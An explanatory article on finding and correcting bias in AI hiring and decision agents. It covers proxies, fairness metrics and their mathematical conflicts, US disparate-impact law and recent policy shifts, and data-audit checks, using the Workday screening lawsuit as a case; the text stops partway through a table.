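# Correcting bias in AI agents: reweighting, adversarial debiasing and repeated audits

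## How biased training data reaches an agent's decisions

Bias correction in machine learning means trying to find and reduce unjustified differences in how an automated system treats groups of people. Researchers developed most of its methods on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". The same problem arises with AI agents, which take steps towards a goal, such as searching a database, calling another program or turning down an application. Classifiers and agents both learn from records of what people wrote and decided, and if those people discriminated, the records contain that discrimination.

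### A job application that nobody may have read

Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its tools for screening job applicants. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He applied for one customer service job, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that software had rejected him automatically. She allowed the claim that the tools have unequal effects to proceed, but dismissed the claim that Workday intended those effects.

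Workday disputes these allegations. In court filings of November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argued that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim. The next hearing is on March 9, 2027. The complaint describes a simple agent that reads an application, compares it with a job posting, and advances or rejects the applicant without review by a recruiter.

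Race, age and disability are protected attributes, which means that the law or a system's designer forbids treating people unequally because of them. A résumé can reveal these attributes without stating them. Mobley's lists a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and the year 1995, so a reader or a model can guess his race, sex and approximate age. A feature that lets a model infer a protected attribute is called a proxy. Postcodes are often proxies too. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes the suit's further claim that gaps in an employment history are a proxy for disability or illness. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If a tool advances 30 of 100 applicants over forty, their selection rate is 30%.

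The court used "agent" in the older legal sense of someone to whom an employer has delegated a task, but its reasoning comes close to the technical meaning. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The court held that Workday could be an agent because its tools allegedly reject applicants themselves.

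### Where an agent's data comes from

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text. Several kinds of data shape an agent's behaviour. Developers first train the model on pretraining text, a very large collection of web pages, books and code. They then train it on example task records, such as transcripts of someone reading a résumé and filling in an assessment form. They also use human preference labels, which record which of two responses a rater liked better. Many developers also train the model in simulated environments, where a program or another model scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, the agent reads documents and stored memories while it works, such as the job posting, the applicant's résumé, a company hiring guide and its own notes from earlier sessions.

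Everything in that list except the documents and memories is training data, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This includes rewards, which aren't collected in advance, because each scored attempt works as a training example. Documents and memories are only inputs, so their influence ends when someone removes them, unless a developer later trains on the transcripts. Changing the training data therefore won't correct a biased hiring guide that the agent reads before every decision.

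Bias can enter by any of these routes. Example records reflect the habits of the recruiters who produced them, and a practice environment that rewards agreement with past hiring decisions also rewards any discrimination in those decisions. The run-time routes have received less attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two, retrieval bias and memory bias. Retrieval bias arises because search components favour material that is recent, well documented and in a widely used language. A question about a benefit scheme asked in Santali, a language of eastern India, therefore gets an answer from an English circular or no answer at all. As a remedy, the publication proposes auditing what the document collection covers rather than placing a fairness constraint on the model. Memory bias arises when an agent records an inference about a person once, such as "likely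 low income", and carries it into every later dealing with them.

An agent's memories of a user can also affect other people. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests hiring assistants that learn over successive days which of a recruiter's requirements are strict and which are flexible. An assistant that learns when a recruiter bends the rules will presumably also learn for which candidates. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) points out that such prejudice is hard to spot in stored notes because users tend to present it as personal history. To detect the effect of biased memories, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflect a particular bias, such as impatience. The bias counts as a cause only if the biased memories degrade the calls significantly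 more than the neutral ones do.

### Three faults in the data

Training data can be faulty in different ways, and the cure for one fault may do nothing for another.

A dataset may hold too few examples of a group. Suppose a hiring record covers 10,000 applicants from one group and 100 from another, and half of each group succeeded. The standard error of an estimated success rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of examples, so it is 0.5 percentage points for the larger group and 5 for the smaller. Ordinary training does little to correct for this, because it minimizes the average error over all examples and only about 1% of them come from the smaller group. The remedy is to collect more examples from that group.

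Label bias occurs when unfair past decisions or judgements distort the recorded outcomes. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) imagine an employment bureau that wants to automate part of how it matches candidates to jobs. It labels a match successful if the company hired the applicant. But companies systematically favoured white men for senior board posts, so the label records whom they wanted, which only partly reflects who suited the job. More data of this kind does not correct the bias and may lead the model to learn the companies' prejudice more precisely.

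Features can also measure groups unequally. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's summary of the complaint, Mobley objects to personality tests on which people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse. If that is right, the same score reflects different levels of ability in different groups. This could happen even if the dataset had plenty of examples from each group and accurate outcomes.

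A dataset free of all these faults can still produce a discriminatory model. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a model trained on correct records will predict risk more accurately by using ethnicity, but using it would still be illegal. The data does not contain that legal constraint, so someone has to impose it on the model.

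### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

The obvious response is to remove race, sex or age from the data. Workday makes a similar argument in its public defence, saying that its software considers applicants' qualifications and ignores their race, age and any disability (The Next Web, *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*).

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute. They trained decision trees (models that classify a case through a series of simple tests) with and without the attribute, and compared the gap between two groups' selection rates in the predictions.

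| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (percentage points) | Gap after deleting it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census income (US) | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crimes (US) | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91 | 17.92 |

In the census income data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, deleting the sex column did not shrink the gap between men and women. One likely reason is that the remaining columns include family relationship, which can take the values "husband" and "wife". Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the US lenders who marked neighbourhoods, many of them Black, in red on maps and refused mortgages there, so they did not need to ask about anyone's race. Deletion can sometimes reduce the gap a fair amount, as it did in the Dutch data, although the 18 points that remained is still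 large. Removing the strongest proxies as well typically narrows the gap further, but it lowers accuracy because proxies also carry legitimate information.

Deletion is harder in free text, where almost any detail can be a proxy. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés, without names, for jobs in Singapore. They then made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The language models they tested recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 (F1 combines precision and completeness, and 1 is perfect) and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. When the résumés no longer listed languages, one model's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. Clues to gender were spread across the other details, so no single deletion would have hidden it.

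The same details affected outcomes. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese and white men did best and those suggesting Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. When the models compared résumés in pairs, the average gap in win rate between the best- and worst-treated groups was about 7 percentage points. A robotics club might indicate technical interest as well as gender, but when the only difference was the stated language, and the job required no particular language, the version listing Chinese still won most often in all four models the researchers checked. The researchers deliberately used stereotyped markers, so the experiment shows that models are vulnerable to such cues but doesn't estimate how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

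Deleting the attribute also makes it impossible to check for bias by calculating selection rates by group. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the Workday case, the company said in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Several definitions of fairness compare groups, and a small invented example can show how they differ. A screening agent handles 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Assessors have separately recorded which applicants suited the job.

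| | Suited, advanced | Suited, rejected | Unsuited, advanced | Unsuited, rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 52% |
| Group B | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 | 31% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and the agent misses it by 21 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B this is 31/52, or about 0.60, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation.

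Equalized odds instead requires equal error rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants the agent advances, which is 10% in both groups (4 of 40 in group A and 7 of 70 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of suited applicants it rejects, which is 20% in both (12 of 60 and 6 of 30). The agent therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails the four-fifths rule badly. The two criteria conflict in this way whenever the groups differ in their recorded share of suited applicants and the agent does better than chance.

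The table relies on recorded suitability, which can be wrong. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced and wrongly marked 20 suited members of group B as unsuited, and the agent, trained on similar assessments, advanced only 2 of them. Group B then had 50 suited applicants, of whom the agent advanced 26. The agent's actual false negative rate would be 48% for group B and 20% for group A, but the table would still show perfect equalized odds.

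### Where a correction can act

A developer can correct the training data before training begins. Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders call "reweighing", gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome are no longer associated. They also tried changing the labels of borderline cases, and duplicating or dropping examples. A developer can instead change the training itself. In adversarial debiasing, a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from what the first model produces, and the first model is penalized when the adversary succeeds. A developer can also train as usual and then adjust the outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

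Adjusting outputs needs no retraining, but setting separate cut-offs for each group requires the protected attribute at the moment of decision. Kamiran and Calders rejected separate cut-offs for practical use, partly because a decision-maker may have to defend using that attribute in court. An employer that rents a language model cannot reweight its pretraining text, so it has to work with the instructions, the documents and the outputs. An agent's outputs have to be corrected before it acts, because correcting a score later does not undo a rejection email it has already sent.

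### What changes when the system acts

A recruiter can disagree with software that only recommends. An agent that rejects applicants on its own removes that check from each decision, and it can do so at great scale. HRD America's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* cites a figure from court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software, though that figure does not show how many of those decisions a person made. Random variation in scores also becomes more serious. When the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, it found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. A recruiter who saw both scores would probably look again, but an agent that rejects an applicant on the first score never generates a second one to compare.

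Agents also make many small decisions in sequence, and small differences between groups compound. Suppose an application must pass five stages, and group B passes each one at 95% of group A's rate. Each stage is well above the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold, but the overall impact ratio is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is below it.

The sequence of steps around a model also affects an agent's decisions. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared a single model call with an exchange between an employer's agent and a candidate's agent, which took a median of eight calls per decision on borderline applications. They matched the two procedures to advance similar numbers of applications. With GPT-5.5, the single call consistently advanced 43 borderline applications and the exchange 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. The exchange began with a word-matching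 rule that rejected 203 of 600 applications before any model read them. Debiasing the model would not change such a rule. The results show that the procedure affects which applications advance, but Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis, so the results do not show that it favours any group.

It is unclear whether bias generally gets worse when a model takes actions rather than only writing text. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, predicted that a model could write even-handed text and still act unequally, and that adding layers of procedure would widen the gap. Neither prediction held in the four models they tested. They found a small effect in hiring, but it ran opposite to the usual direction, with names suggesting white men scoring lowest. However, each test condition was a single model call that carried out no actions, so the experiment has little bearing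 on agents that take many real steps.

Finally, an agent's actions affect what evidence is available later. An applicant the agent wrongly advances may be hired and perform badly, which the records would show. But if the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, that person never does the job, so the records contain no evidence of the error, and a developer who trains the next version on those records may repeat it.

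## Choosing which disparity to correct

A developer first has to decide which difference between groups to reduce. The screening agent in the earlier example satisfied equalized odds but failed the four-fifths rule, so one developer could consider it finished while another could consider it badly biased. Better engineering won't settle their disagreement, because the usual targets conflict mathematically.

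### Three agents and one pool of applicants

Another common target is predictive parity, which requires a favourable decision to be equally reliable in every group. This means each group must have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of advanced applicants who are suited. The table compares three invented agents that screen the same pool as before, in which 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B are suited.

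| Agent's target | Group | Suited, advanced | Unsuited, advanced | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | A | 48 | 4 | 52% | 10% | 20% | 92% |
| | B | 24 | 7 | 31% | 10% | 20% | 77% |
| Predictive parity | A | 48 | 12 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| | B | 24 | 6 | 30% | 9% | 20% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | A | 42 | 3 | 45% | 8% | 30% | 93% |
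| | B | 27 | 18 | 45% | 26% | 10% | 60% |

Each agent meets its own target and misses the other two. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group who are suited according to the records), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

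The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are suited, and the agent advances (1−FNR)pN of them. Those people make up a share PPV of everyone it advances, so it advances (1−PPV)/PPV times as many unsuited people as suited ones. Dividing the number of unsuited people it advances by the (1−p)N unsuited people in the group gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a developer requires a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. For group A, with a base rate of 0.6, the false positive rate is 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30. For group B, with a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.09. An unsuited applicant from group A is therefore more than three times as likely to advance as one from group B. The developer could equalize the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates or the PPVs differ, but cannot equalize all three while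 the base rates differ.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. The two findings are compatible. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false negative rates were equal across the groups, the identity implies that Black defendants would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

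Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that output a probability, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Such a system can meet all three of the following conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, about 70% of people who score 0.7 are positive cases (here, suited applicants), and likewise for other scores. Balance for the positive class means that positive cases have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same of negative cases.

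To prove this, let y be the average score of suited applicants and x the average score of unsuited ones. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1−p)x, or p(1−y) = (1−p)x. If y is less than 1, then p/(1−p) = x/(1−y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, x must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

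Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of those two exceptions. Their result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human assessors. The conflict shrinks as base rates converge. If group B's base rate were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the false positive rates in the worked example would be 0.30 and 0.20.

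### Whether to trust the labels

These theorems don't determine which target to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation. The choice depends largely on whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. An auditor needs those outcomes to calculate the base rate, both error rates and the PPV, but not to calculate selection rates.

Someone who trusts the labels has good reason to prefer equalized odds. It lets selection rates differ when the groups differ in suitability, but requires that suited applicants have the same chance of selection in every group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed the criterion in 2016, also argued that it gives decision-makers a reason to gather better information about groups for whom their predictions are poor. The appeal of predictive parity and calibration is that they ensure a score means the same thing for everyone,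 so whoever reads it has no reason to interpret it differently by group.

Bias in the labels affects all of these criteria. For COMPAS, the label was future arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then the 51% and 39% partly measure policing, and a model that equalizes error rates against those labels reproduces the difference.

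Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the labels, but it treats every difference in base rates as unfair. If the labels for the invented applicants are correct, an agent with perfect knowledge would advance 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. To advance equal numbers, it would have to reject suited members of A, advance unsuited members of B, or both, making at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. If the labels are biased as in the earlier example, so that group B really has 50 suited members, an agent can achieve demographic parity with only 10 mistakes. An agent that reproduces the biased labels exactly would satisfy equalized odds when measured against those labels, but it would wrongly reject 20 suited people from group B.

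The main argument for demographic parity in hiring is that the label is often an earlier employer's decision, which may be biased. Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination as a gap in selection rates for much the same reason. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

Even when the labels are accurate, people can disagree about whether to correct a disparity. Group B might really have fewer suitable applicants because its schools were worse. Some people think an employer should offset that disadvantage, while others think it shouldn't have to, because it didn't cause the disadvantage. Data can't resolve this disagreement. A partial compromise is to compare selection rates only among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as those who hold the licence a job requires. This helps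 if access to the licence was fair, but otherwise the comparison leaves out people who were unfairly kept from getting one.

Two other definitions focus on individuals instead of group averages. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, two people's chances of receiving each outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them on an agreed scale of how different they are. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by carelessly picking unqualified members of a minority, whose poor performance would then seem to justify excluding the group later. Individual fairness would forbid that. However, someone has to decide how similar two applicants are for a given job, and if the scale they choose is prejudiced, the system's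 decisions will be too.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. Testing for this takes more than changing the name on a résumé. If an applicant's sex influenced their hobbies or led to a career break, those details have to change in the imagined case too. A developer therefore needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in the file, and data alone usually can't show which causal model is right. In practice, testers often settle for changing only the name or another signal of group membership.

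### What US law allows

The law may limit the methods a developer can use to pursue a chosen target. US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects someone because of race. Disparate impact doesn't require proof of intent, and arises when a rule that applies to everyone disproportionately excludes one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers.

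Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, now contains a three-step test for disparate-impact claims, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

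Bias correction is most directly relevant to the third step. Suppose a developer trains two models that predict job performance equally well, but one rejects far fewer women. That model is presumably evidence that the employer had an alternative.

An employer can also break the law by correcting a disparity too directly. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would have been liable if it had used the results.

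Congress banned one kind of correction in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When selecting people for jobs or promotions, an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawmakers were reacting to "race-norming", in which public employment services reported how candidates' test scores ranked within their racial group. The ban appears to rule out separate cut-offs for each group, the simplest route to equalized odds in hiring. But the statute doesn't define "employment related tests", so it isn't certain that an agent's scoring of a résumé would count as one.

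The law is less clear on whether a developer may use the protected attribute only in training. Reweighting and adversarial debiasing both use it this way, and the finished model then scores everyone by the same rule without receiving the attribute. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that removing unfairness while designing a model is different from giving anyone a preference. *Ricci* offers some support for this, because the majority wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

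The Office of Legal Counsel took a much stricter view of such steps. It wrote that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. Its memo does not discuss machine learning, but reweighting a dataset to equalize selection rates has a similar purpose. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova also weakened the claim that models corrected this way treat everyone alike, by showing that such models can learn to reward proxies for group membership. In their invented hiring example, the model favoured long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

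Developers have a stronger legal position when they can justify a change without reference to racial balance. Removing a personality test that doesn't predict performance, or replacing an inaccurate label, improves the model's predictions and may also narrow the racial disparity.

### The federal retreat and the states' response

In April 2024 federal agencies said that existing civil rights law covered automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had published advice on how algorithms could cause disparate impact in hiring.

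On April 23, 2025, President Trump changed federal policy with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), quotes its aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also made enforcement a low priority for agencies. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies have wide discretion over which cases they bring.

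The EEOC then set September 30, 2025 as its target for closing nearly all open charges based solely on disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the equivalent standard, the "effects test", from its equal credit opportunity rule, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The test had been in the rule since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

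The Office of Legal Counsel issued its memo on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent. The office reasoned that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers will make decisions based on race to protect themselves. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

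The office therefore read all three steps of the test in employers' favour. An employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A worker must prove that the specific practice, and no outside factor, caused the disparity. The worker must also prove that the proposed alternative would be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

This reading would make it much harder to challenge a hiring agent. A model trained to imitate past hiring decisions could probably pass as "helpful", even if nobody had shown that it predicts good work. A rejected applicant who can't inspect the system would also struggle to identify which of its steps caused the disparity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for the older approach of checking whether a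 screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about employers adjusting results by race has some basis, as *Ricci* shows, but a standard as loose as "helpful" seems to leave the word "necessity" in the statute with little meaning.

*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted on October 8, 2026, to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. These are apparently the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule.

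Fourteen states have taken the opposite position. In September 2026 their attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* through the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They wrote that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress.

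Neither their guidance nor the federal memo binds courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the memo does not amend Title VII or remove private or state-law claims. The memo also does not address age discrimination, including the age claim in the Workday case. In lending, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate-impact liability still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

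An employer that stops measuring selection rates may therefore still lose a private or state lawsuit, and one that adjusts results by race risks a federal claim of disparate treatment. Measuring remains useful under either view, because even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

### A decision procedure

A developer can work through the choice in this order:

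1. Find out who or what produced the label, and check it against an independent measure if one exists.
2. If the label holds up, equalize the error that does the most harm. If it doesn't, look for a better label and compare selection rates in the meantime.
3. Establish whether the correction uses the protected attribute in testing, in training or at the moment of decision, and whether the law allows that use. The EU has its own rule on processing sensitive data.
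4. Report the measures that were not chosen, since some of them will almost certainly be unequal.

In hiring, the usual label is a recruiter's earlier decision, which deserves the least trust. Work sample results are better, and so are performance records if managers rated people fairly. Without either, the developer should compare selection rates and treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for the feature or step that caused it. If that feature doesn't predict good work, the developer should remove it. In the US, the agent should apply the same cut-off to everyone.

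In lending, repayment is a more objective label, although a lender observes it only for people who received loans. The error to watch is refusing people who would have repaid. The lender also needs calibrated scores because it may use them to set interest rates. Under the impossibility results, it usually can't have both calibration and equal error rates. One reasonable approach is to keep a calibrated score with a single cut-off, then look for better information, such as rent records, about the group that is wrongly refused more often.

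In medical triage, the label should record illness. Past spending on care is a poor substitute if one group receives less treatment for the same condition. Rates of disease can differ between groups for medical reasons, and demographic parity would then direct care to the wrong patients. Missing an emergency is usually the worst error, so equal false negative rates are a sensible target. Suppose a condition affects 10% of one group and 2% of another, and the agent's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in each group. Half of the flagged patients in the first group have the condition, but only about 16% of those in the second group do. Staff need to know this in advance, because if many false alarms lead them to ignore flags for the second group, they will miss the emergencies that the agent caught.

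## Checking the training data for bias

After choosing which disparity to correct, a developer needs to find its cause. The same gap in selection rates can result from having too few examples of a group or from past recruiters' prejudice, so the developer has to examine the data itself. Most of this can be done with six checks. They are best done in order, because comparing hiring rates is of little use until the developer knows who recorded the outcomes and which applicants are missing.

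### Inventory the sources

An inventory lists every dataset that shapes the agent, from pretraining text to the programs that score its practice attempts. For each one, the developer records who collected it and when, whom it covers, who labelled it and under what instructions, and what was later removed. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard format for this in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its fixed set of questions also covers why the dataset exists, what uses suit it and who maintains it.

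Routine details in a dataset's documentation, such as how long records are kept, are often useful for finding bias. If a company deletes rejected applications after six months but keeps the files of people it hired, its older records contain only successful applicants. A reviewer who looked only at the columns would not notice that the rejections were missing.

An inventory describes how the data came about, but it doesn't measure bias. Its quality depends on what the dataset's creators remember and are willing to disclose. They often disclose little. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that outsiders know very little about who labels most of the preference datasets used to train language models.

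### Compare the groups with a reference population

The developer next compares each group's share of the data with its share of the people the agent will deal with. Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency, uses a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 of its records from September 2017 to September 2022 and compared them with Spain's official labour force survey. Each record paired one candidate with one vacancy.

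Women made up 51.5% of the candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, so a check by sex alone would have raised no concern. But people aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of the labour force, did not appear at all. Galdón-Clavell gives three possible reasons. The agency may have failed to register older people, search practices or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset while cleaning it. Each would need a different remedy. Reweighting couldn't correct a model trained on these records, because there are no examples of applicants over 54 to give more weight to.

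The result depends on the reference population. The whole labour force is a reasonable choice for a public agency that serves a whole city, although people looking for work differ somewhat from people who have it. For a nursing vacancy, qualified nurses would be a better comparison. Developers should count people as well as rows, because in data like Barcelona's, a candidate whom staff matched with twenty vacancies appears in twenty rows.

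Even if every group's share is right, the data may still record unfair treatment of the people in it.

### When the group is missing

All of this requires knowing who belongs to which group. In Barcelona, 24.0% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. (The 24% may refer to candidates' files and not to the pairings with vacancies, because the audit also counts more than 240,000 pairings each for men and women.)

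Gaps of that size can hide a large disparity. Suppose a dataset covers 380 men, 380 women and 240 people of unknown gender, and recruiters advanced 30% of each group. Among people of known gender, the impact ratio for women is 1.0. But if the 72 unknown people who advanced were all men and the 168 who didn't were all women, the true selection rates would be 41% for men and 21% for women, an impact ratio of about 0.51. That worst case is unlikely, but calculating it shows a developer how large the disparity could be.

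The best source of data on applicants' groups is the applicants themselves, ideally through a separate form that recruiters never see. Some won't answer, and those who expect discrimination may be the least willing. The Barcelona data had only 285 entries for people recorded as non-binary or "other". Galdón-Clavell suggests that such reluctance, or the design of the form, may partly explain the low number.

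The alternative is to infer the group from names or places. US lenders and regulators have often used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures for surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose two groups are equally large nationally, and group B makes up 60% of people with a certain surname and 80% of people in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood belongs to group B are then 60/40 × 80/20, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

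Random errors in inferring group membership make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose recruiters advance 50% of group A and 38% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.76. If the groups are equally large and the method assigns 10% of each group to the other, the apparent selection rates are 48.8% and 39.2%. The ratio rises to just over 0.80, so the data passes the four-fifths rule only because of the errors.

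In practice, though, errors in inferring race are rarely random. A method that infers race from neighbourhood identifies members of a minority most easily in segregated areas. If those areas are also poorer, a disparity in lending will look larger than it is. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues studied mortgage applications in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) and found that assigning people to a race whenever the estimated probability passed a cut-off generally overstated the disparity.

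A developer who has to infer people's groups should therefore ask a random sample of them for their actual group, estimate the error rate for each group and correct the totals. The guesses should never go into an individual's file, where an agent might treat them as facts. The method doesn't work for some attributes, because names and postcodes don't reveal who is non-binary and reveal little about disability.

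### Compare favourable labels by group and within strata

Once groups have been recorded or estimated, the developer can compare how often each one received the favourable label, first overall and then within strata. Strata are subsets of similar cases, such as applications for the same type of job. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their measure of discrimination with ten invented applicants, and splitting those applicants by job type gives a different impression from the totals.

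| Job type | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Education | No applicants | 0 of 3 |
| All jobs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

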